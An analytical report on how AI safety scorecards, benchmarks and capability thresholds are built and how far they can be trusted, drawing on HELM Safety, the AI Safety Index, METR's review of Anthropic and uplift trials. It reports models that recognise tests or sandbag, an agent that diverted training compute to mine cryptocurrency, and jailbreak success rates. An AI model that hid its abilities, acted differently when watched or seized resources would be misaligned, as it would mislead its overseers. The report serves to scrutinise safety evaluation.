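Some of these qualities conflict. Gray Swan, a testing company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of how AI models behave on safety tests, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This removes one source of error, but outsiders can't judge the items. The Future of Life Institute prefers companies' own documents to secondary reports. This gives its reviewers more direct evidence, but the companies choose what to publish. The institute can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

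| Evidence | Produced by | Can an outsider check it? | What it shows directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety results | Stanford University | largely, from the scores for each item | how a model answers test prompts |
| Gray Swan results | a testing company | partly, because the items are private | how often attacks succeed or agents cheat |
| Safety framework | the company | only that the text exists | what the company says it will do |
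| Survey answers | the company | rarely | what the company says it does |
| News reports of military use | journalists | sometimes | what sources told the journalists |

Even third-party test results can be less direct evidence of risk than they look. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, has a 1.4 per cent chance of getting past its safeguards. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure for one attempt is still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

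That test dates from November 2026. The AI Safety Index judged OpenAI partly on tests of an older model, GPT-5.5. Age matters less for evidence about a company's legal structure, which changes more slowly than its models.

### From one prompt to a Current Harms grade

HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in the index's Current Harms domain, and HarmBench is one of the five tests that HELM Safety averages. An answer to a HarmBench prompt goes through these steps before it affects a company's grade:

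| Step | What happens | What this loses or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the model answers 400 fixed requests | that it would treat real users' requests similarly |
| Judging | two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, score each answer on a five-point scale | that the judges are right |
| Item score | HELM averages the two judges' scores | any disagreement between the judges |
| HarmBench score | HELM averages the items | which requests the model failed, and how dangerous they were |
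| HELM Safety score | HELM averages the five tests | the model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Domain grade | reviewers weigh the score against other evidence, and the institute averages their grades | how much the score counted |

Stewart and colleagues warn that a failed item reflects the two judges' opinion, not an established fact. HarmBench's designers instead used a trained classifier to count successful attacks, which might give different results, so a HarmBench score from HELM may not be comparable with one from another laboratory. OpenAI made one of the judges, GPT-4o, which also scores OpenAI's models. HELM publishes the judges' scores for each item, so a researcher could check whether GPT-4o scores those models more generously than Llama does.

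Averaging the items hides serious failures. If a model complied fully with all 56 of HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological harm, its HarmBench score would fall by at most 0.14 and its HELM Safety score by less than 0.03. Alibaba Cloud's model has the highest HELM Safety score of the eight in the index, 0.98. With those failures, it would score about 0.95 and still rank third.

The next average, HELM Safety, can make models with different test results look nearly the same to a buyer. DeepSeek's model averages 0.80 and Z.ai's averages 0.81. But DeepSeek's scores 0.68 on HarmBench and 0.90 on XSTest, which checks the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, while Z.ai's scores 0.80 and 0.46 on the same tests.

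Google DeepMind's score contains an unexplained discrepancy. The grading sheet lists its Gemini model at 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and at 0.87 on average. That average fits only if HELM left BBQ out, because including the zero would give 0.70. Random guessing would get about a third of BBQ's questions right, so the zero probably reflects a technical problem, such as answers in the wrong format. Leaving it out may be reasonable, but it changes Gemini's rank from second from last to level with xAI's model.

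A similar check finds a problem with the scores for AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 tests of whether models refuse improper requests. The sheet lists Gemini's average as 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. A weighted average can't be lower than all of its parts, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the average includes something the sheet doesn't list.

The index also combines evidence about different versions of a model. For xAI, it takes risk assessment from the report on Grok 4.1, fine-tuning policy from Grok 4.2 and benchmark results from Grok 4.3.

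These errors may have little effect on the final grade. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators equally, HarmBench would account for about 2 per cent of the Current Harms grade. Alibaba Cloud received only a C− despite its top HELM Safety score. xAI had the same HELM average as Google DeepMind but received an F, largely because of the sexual images its chatbot had produced. The reviewers' private weights probably affect the grade more than any error in HarmBench does.

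Those weights also apply to evidence of very uneven quality. The institute warns reviewers that some claims about military use rely on contested or unverified reporting. One reviewer nevertheless criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and in its summary the institute links this criticism to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Newspapers reported that Anthropic's Claude model may have been involved in the targeting. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and a US military investigation was still under way when the institute compiled its evidence.

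### Written commitments and actual practice

SaferAI's rubric scores written commitments and gives zero to anything a company's safety framework doesn't mention. It would therefore rank a company that publishes an excellent framework and ignores it above one that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that outsiders can't tell such companies apart without independent audits. They reply that the rubric covers practices companies ought to document publicly. On that view, a low score is a fair criticism of the document, but it doesn't show what the company does. They are also cautious about crediting practices described elsewhere. For example, Anthropic described open-ended searches for unknown dangers in a 2022 paper but may have stopped doing them since.

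A company can also fail to keep its written commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits.

Legal penalties could bring companies' practice closer to what they write. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives a careful company a reason to promise less. If the company did so, SaferAI would lower the company's score, because the rubric gives "we may consider" less credit than "we will".

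In a record of incidents, though, keeping quiet can make a company look better. Anthropic itself reported that attackers had used Claude in a campaign against about thirty organisations, and Alibaba described in a research paper how one of its AI agents had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. A publisher that counts incidents without considering who disclosed them will penalise companies for disclosing them, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Alibaba credit for dealing with the problem properly.

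### What silence reveals

How much we can learn from a company's silence depends on how much reason a careful company would have to stay silent. Suppose half of all companies have a good whistleblowing policy. These companies have little reason to withhold it, so 80 per cent of them publish it, compared with 30 per cent of companies with a poor policy. Only 22 per cent of the silent companies would then have a good policy, so silence would be fairly strong evidence of a problem.

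Protection against theft is different, because details could help a thief. If 40 per cent of companies with good security describe it and 30 per cent of those with poor security do, then 46 per cent of the silent companies have good security, only slightly less than the original 50 per cent. A rubric that gives zero for silence in both cases treats this weak evidence as if it were strong.

The AI Safety Index has no single rule for missing evidence:

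| What is missing | How the index treats it |
|---|---|
| Details of a whistleblowing policy | gives zero |
| A policy on fine-tuning a company's best model | assumes that the public can't fine-tune it, which is the safer situation |
| Direct evidence that Chinese companies label AI-generated content | records "yes", because a national standard requires labels |
| Alibaba Cloud's result on one of six tests in a set from the Center for AI Safety | uses the average of the other five |
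| Reports about how a company treats whistleblowers | lets reviewers decide, and they disagreed |

Each choice may be defensible, but together they favour some companies over others. For the "yes" on labelling, the institute uses a legal duty as evidence of what companies do, although it also notes that the Chinese government has acted against companies that didn't comply.

Skipping a test can also make a company look better. Alibaba Cloud averages 56.3 on five of the Center for AI Safety's tests, where lower scores are better, and Google DeepMind averages 57.7 on six. Alibaba Cloud has no result for the sixth test, which measures how well AI agents resist attacks. A score above about 65 on that test would have put it behind Google DeepMind, and five of the seven companies with a result scored 68 or higher.

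### Best-case and worst-case scores

A publisher can avoid guessing at missing items by calculating the score twice, once with the lowest possible value for each and once with the highest. Suppose a domain has six equally weighted indicators, scored from 0 to 4, and a company has scores of 3, 3, 2 and 4, with two missing.

| Treatment of the missing scores | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 12 / 6 | 2.0 (C) |
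| Leave them out | 12 / 4 | 3.0 (B) |
| Best case | (12 + 8) / 6 | 3.33 (B+) |

The width of this range is the missing share of the weight multiplied by the length of the scale, here 2/6 × 4, or 1.33. A rival with complete evidence and a score of 1.8 is certainly worse on this rubric. A rival with 2.5 could be better or worse, so the publisher shouldn't rank the two.

The same method shows how much Meta's missing benchmark results matter. If the five indicators behind its D− for Current Harms averaged 0.7, the lowest score that earns that grade, and all nine indicators should count equally, the true domain score could be anywhere from 0.39 (an F) to 2.17 (a C). But the domain is only a sixth of the overall score, which would stay between about 1.27 and 1.57. Meta would remain fourth at either end of that range.

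The extremes are often unrealistic, but a publisher can narrow the range with results from the company's previous model, as long as it labels them as estimates. The method also works only for gaps that the publisher knows about, so it misses incidents that nobody has reported.

### Developers' reports and outside evaluations

Reuel and colleagues used their 0-to-3 scale for detail to compare what developers and outsiders publish about AI's effects on society. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers and 20 from both. The study covered seven areas: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

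Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' reports averaged 0.77. The gap appeared in all seven areas, but part of it comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party work that evaluated these areas, but they counted developers' reports even when the reports didn't mention them. The result shows that detailed third-party evaluations exist, but these evaluations concentrated on popular models, especially American ones, so it doesn't show that every model is covered well.

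Outsiders also can't fill every gap. Only a developer can reliably say how much its training cost or how it treated its data workers, and just 8 per cent of release reports discussed those workers. Reporting on the environment has declined, from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025.

In ten interviews, developers gave different reasons for disclosing little. One said companies avoid environmental reporting because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others described lacking good methods and staff. Silence is a bad sign if a company is protecting its image, but it may also mean only that nobody has measured anything.

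Companies that are open about one subject can be reticent about another. Seven companies have both an average from this study and an Information Sharing grade in the AI Safety Index:

| Company | Detail on social impacts (0–3) | Information Sharing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | B− |
| Meta | 1.18 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | D− |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | B− |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | B+ |
| Mistral | 0.32 | D− |
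| Z.ai | 0.29 | D |

The correlation between the study and the index is only 0.28. The study covers several years of models and the index covers a company's recent conduct, so their results needn't agree. But Anthropic has the index's best grade for sharing information, even though it reported less about social impacts than DeepSeek did. A "transparency" dimension should therefore specify what companies are expected to disclose.

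### Reports on dangerous capabilities

Rules for reporting tests of dangerous abilities are becoming stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's summaries, companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must use the best available methods to draw out a model's full ability. They must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to state, by the time they release a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently meet this duty by reporting that none were involved. China has no binding national rules on testing for these risks.

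The Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements for safety frameworks. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer will have to publish a summary and a redacted report. The audits could help separate companies that follow their frameworks from those that don't, although a company that follows its framework may still have a weak one.

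The institute's review of reports on nine flagship models found large gaps:

| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Methods for drawing out the model's full ability | 5 |
| Tests for scheming or other misaligned behaviour | 5 |
| Tests of how well the model can do AI research | 4 |
| Outside safety testing before release | 4 |
| A controlled trial of how much the model helps people do harm | 0 |
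| Independent review of the company's own safety tests | 0 |

The four companies with outside testing were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Both pay testers, say payment doesn't depend on the findings, and make the final decision about what their model reports include. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after broad use of the model inside the company, so they couldn't have prevented harm from that use.

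Some of the evidence concerns earlier models. Anthropic ran controlled trials of biological risk with Claude Opus 4.6 but not with Opus 4.7, the model in the index. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its tests. Older results can be useful if the new model is only slightly more capable, but the company has to show that it is.

### Models that recognise tests

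A test result is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the test prompts, it will score 89 per cent. If a later version recognises nine in ten, the score will rise to 96 per cent, although the model still refuses only 80 per cent of real requests.

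Tests of dangerous abilities can also understate how dangerous a model is if the model deliberately does badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers have started to look for both problems. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading sheets record that Google DeepMind used automatic checks for sandbagging and had people read transcripts for signs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognised a test. The company also found this model was better than its predecessor at working out its own situation, though not consistently. Meta gave the testing organisation Apollo Research access to study whether its model recognised tests. OpenAI built tests from real coding work inside the company, and these should be harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

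A rubric's publisher could ask developers for separate results on prompts the model seemed to recognise as tests and prompts it didn't. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the combined score, but a small one would be less informative because a model can recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

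## Checking where capability thresholds are set

A capability threshold turns evidence about a model into a yes-or-no decision, so a small error near the line can change what a developer does. To check a threshold, a reader can write out the reasoning that leads from a feared harm to a number on a test. Take the fear that someone with a science degree uses a model to make a biological weapon:

| Link | Example | Evidence it needs |
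|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | a graduate releases a known pathogen and thousands of people die | an account of who might try, what steps they would take and how often they fail now |
| Ability | the model coaches the person through the steps that defeat most amateurs | proof that amateurs fail for lack of advice, not for lack of materials or manual skill |
| Test | 100 questions about laboratory problems | results showing that people do better laboratory work with models that score higher |
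| Cut-off | 50 correct answers | an argument that models below the line give too little help to matter, and an estimate of the error |

The developer ought to derive the cut-off from its risk tolerance, which it can't do without stating one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups a year try to make such a weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is then about 1 in 2,000. If the developer will accept 1 in 1,000, its model may at most double each group's chance. The developer can then look for the test score at which models begin to give that much help.

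SaferAI scored every company below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. This matters because a company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when the company loosens it. Stelling and colleagues note that many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. They also want a safety margin below each threshold, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

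### The thresholds of three developers

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers the widest range of domains. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

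| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | helps people with basic training make known weapons; replaces the rare experts needed to make new ones | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does the whole job itself | gives substantial help to groups with low or medium resources (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
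| Cyberattacks | no threshold | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks well-defended systems without human help | gives substantial help with high-impact attacks |
| AI research | replaces all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | High: equals a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation, or a model generation in a fifth of the usual time | substantially speeds up progress; fully automates any research team |
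| Sabotage by the model | could sabotage a setting that relies on it heavily | under research, no threshold | exploratory levels |
| Manipulation of people | no threshold | outside the framework | changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High capability level, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, describes High capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented routes.

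The companies give different reasons for their choice of domains. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities each one requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria by being plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only specific dangers that are already named and measurable. The objection is a good one, because the lack of a test doesn't make a danger smaller. OpenAI's list of research topics without thresholds includes sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

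Anthropic also considered ease of measurement. Its fourth threshold covers any research that could upset international security, including energy and weapons research, but for now the company assesses only AI research. It says AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess, and that speeding it up could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

The gaps between the columns affect which findings cross a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the same finding about an Anthropic model would not have crossed any threshold in that policy.

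All three companies describe abilities in words. They set the test and the cut-off later, and can change them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document does not detail its capability tests. Readers can therefore judge the first two links from the policies, but they have to search the reports on individual models to judge the last two.

### How examiners justify a pass mark

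Schools and licensing boards have had to defend cut-offs for decades, sometimes in court. In the best-known method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of experts pictures a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and each panellist estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. Estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for five questions add up to 3.0, which makes that panellist's pass mark 60 per cent. The panellists usually discuss their differences, look at how real candidates performed and revise their estimates. The average of their pass marks becomes the recommended pass mark.

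The panel can also report the standard error of its average pass mark. If ten panellists' pass marks average 62 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 8 / √10, or about 2.5 points. Another panel of the same kind could easily have chosen 59 or 65.

A developer could do the same with biologists, who would picture a model that gives a novice just enough help to exceed the risk tolerance, then estimate its chance of answering each test question correctly. Picturing the model is the weak point, because nobody has seen one at that borderline, whereas teachers have met hundreds of borderline pupils. Even for school tests, a panel of the US National Academy of Education concluded in 1993 that the Angoff method asks people for estimates they can't make well, though other measurement specialists disputed this.

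Examiners have another method, called contrasting groups, which may suit AI better. They find the score that best separates candidates already known to be competent from those known not to be. For AI, the groups would be models that did and did not help novices in controlled trials. Running trials on several models is slow and expensive, but it would base the cut-off on observed results.

With either method, someone still has to decide how competent is competent enough. The examiners' procedure adds a record of who decided, what they were picturing and how far they disagreed. A reader needs this information to challenge the result.

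### Test error near the line

Suppose a developer has justified a cut-off of 50 per cent, and a model would pass 45 per cent of all the questions the developer might ask. On a test of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5 questions. The cut-off is only about one standard deviation above the expected score of 45, so the model will score 50 or more about 18 per cent of the time.

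Developers rarely rely on one test. If the model takes four independent tests of this kind, the chance that it reaches 50 on at least one is 1 − 0.817⁴, or about 55 per cent. A model that is below the line will then more often than not appear to have crossed it somewhere. How the developer combines the tests matters as much as where it puts the line:

| Rule for four tests of 100 questions | True rate 45%: chance of crossing | True rate 55%: chance of crossing |
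|---|---|---|
| Any one test reaches 50 | 55% | over 99% |
| All four tests reach 50 | 0.1% | 56% |
| The tests together reach 200 out of 400 | 2.5% | 98% |

All three rules use the same answers. Pooling those answers works best here because all four tests measure the same ability. If the tests measured different abilities, and any one of those abilities were enough to cause a disaster, pooling would hide a dangerous strength. The developer would then have to accept more false alarms or write longer tests.

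A developer also has to decide whether to act only when the results show that a model has crossed the threshold, or to act unless they rule this out. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra. If the threshold is a true rate of 50 per cent, a developer who wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold must act on any score of 42 or more out of 100. The developer will then also act on a model with a true rate of 40 per cent about 38 per cent of the time. That seems well worth accepting if the harm is a pandemic and acting means a few weeks of extra testing.

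Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting "alert thresholds" on its tests, which it intends models to reach before the critical level. Anthropic's first policy set a fixed buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and better methods). The company dropped it in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Although that is a reason to doubt the sixfold figure, it is a weak reason to state no margin at all.

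These calculations cover only the sampling error from choosing questions. They assume that answers are independent and that the model performs as well as it can. Poor prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model lowers the score on every test, and adding questions doesn't correct this. The cut-off also has error, which adds to the uncertainty. If the standard error is 5 points on a test score and 2.5 on a panel's pass mark, the standard error of the gap between them is √(5² + 2.5²), or about 5.6 points.

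### Trials of whether AI helps novices

Most tests for biological risk ask the model questions. Researchers study separately whether the answers help anybody, using human uplift trials. They give some novices access to an AI model and others only the ordinary internet, then compare the results.

| Trial | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | average score 63% | average score 25% |
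| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | baseline |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) | complete a series of laboratory procedures | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |

Anthropic ran the first trial before releasing Claude Opus 4, and expert graders scored the plans. In the second trial, participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest of eight problem sets. On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have.

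The third trial took place in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

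The headline result supports only limited conclusions, because so few people finished that the trial had little power. By the usual formula, a study of this size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 per cent only if the true figure with AI is at least about 22 per cent, more than three times as high. The interval for single tasks also includes both no help and more help than the doubling in the invented example above. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

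Still, AI made a large difference in the trials where the product was text and at most a modest one where people had to handle cells and equipment. A question-based test resembles the first two trials far more than the third, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would enable a novice to make a weapon. The novice may still fail at the lab work. A low score is more informative if the testers drew out the model's full ability, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the lab work.

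This suggests using question-based tests as an early warning that leads to a trial, not as the threshold itself. But a laboratory trial takes months, and by the end of it the developer may have released two more models. Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this delay by strengthening their safeguards when they could not rule the danger out. Their precaution may well be right, but it makes a company's announcement of stronger safeguards poor evidence that its model has the dangerous ability.

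### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In autumn 2026 a measurement almost exactly matched Anthropic's published threshold for AI research, which is met under either of two conditions. The first is that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company will "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, where automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

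Anthropic counts progress as doubled when two years' worth happens in one. If computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and at double the rate it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The company warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so under a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, their work has to speed up by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine for the start of the acceleration and guesses about ten now, because easy ideas run out faster.

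A staff survey is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a company has reached this threshold. Employees who say that AI has doubled their output would be describing a company well below it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic in May for relying on such a survey in its February risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence of this, because its sample was small and its questions were coarse.

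In its next report, in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

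Describing 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2" was accurate but misleading, because a reader would take it to mean that the result was some distance below 2. Requiring a margin of error would have prevented this kind of statement.

METR published a second document on the same day, 5 November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks, and compared the period since October 2025 with the one from March 2024 to October 2025:

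| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Estimates also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who can see only released models would get a different figure.

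The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is enough under Anthropic's wording, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling, but it would not be enough if AI had to cause the whole doubling.

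Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and did not see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published numbers alone don't establish whether it had, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Five days later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public, stated that the company had met the threshold. As Zinner quotes it, the filing based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

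Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet.

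It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a developer that waits for a clear trend will act late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a determination based on expectations depends on a forecast, and outsiders can't check this one. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material, and the filing doesn't identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date.

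A company is easier to believe when it says it has reached a capability threshold than when it says it hasn't. But the same wording would have let Anthropic say in November that it did not expect a doubling, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it was wrong.

### Judgment or a number

The best case for judgment comes from Anthropic's policy documents, because the company tried fixed rules first. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, it decided that the abilities it had specified did not call for the stronger safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because it thought predefined tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company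 would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

Numbers can also fail to capture what a threshold is for. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it down, so the overall pace stayed the same. The company decided that this would not count, because the threshold was meant to catch progress that feeds on itself. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, and the same may be true of AI abilities in general.

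The case for numerical thresholds rests on a conflict of interest. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it, and they make that decision when the model is ready and rivals are close behind. A number chosen a year earlier is harder to change under that pressure, and if the company does change it, everyone can see the change. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that flexible arguments have a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

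Developers can game a precise threshold by training a model towards a known test, or by stopping measurement when the result is just below the threshold. A number chosen without reasoning, such as a round 50 per cent, looks more objective than a judgment but is not.

The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests. A developer could publish a numerical threshold, with a margin, and commit to act when it is crossed or explain in writing why it won't. Its experts could still call for action earlier on other evidence, but they could not dismiss a crossed threshold without the agreement of an outside reviewer who has seen all the evidence. Anthropic leaves room for part of this when it says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. A twofold acceleration is a late point to start arguing about precise measurements. A threshold at 1.5, with lighter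 duties attached, would have started that argument while there was still some distance to the twofold threshold.

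## Comparing scores with capability, known differences and incidents

A score can rest on sound indicators, careful raters and solid evidence and still be unrelated to anything outside the rubric. A model's safety score should not just reflect its general capability. It should be lower for a model that researchers have deliberately made less safe, and it should be related to the harm that follows when people use the model. Publishers of company scorecards may also hope that their grades change what companies do.

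### Safety scores that follow capability

"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to detect it. Their models are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the work. They took 12 capability benchmarks, found the weighted sum of scores that varied most across 26 chat models, and used that sum as each model's capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer:

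| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | give answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the text | avoid a stereotyped answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, answer not stated | avoid a stereotyped answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoid harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
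| Sycophancy | avoid repeating the answer the user favours | −0.67 |

The capability score accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the 12 capability benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlated with the score at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA could be classed as capability benchmarks.

BBQ, which is also part of HELM Safety, gives opposite results depending on which questions are counted. Questions whose answers are stated in the text largely test reading. BBQ's designers included them only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a measure of safety.

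The choice of formula can have the same effect. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always 90 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60 per cent of the time and always 60 per cent confident. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better), because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

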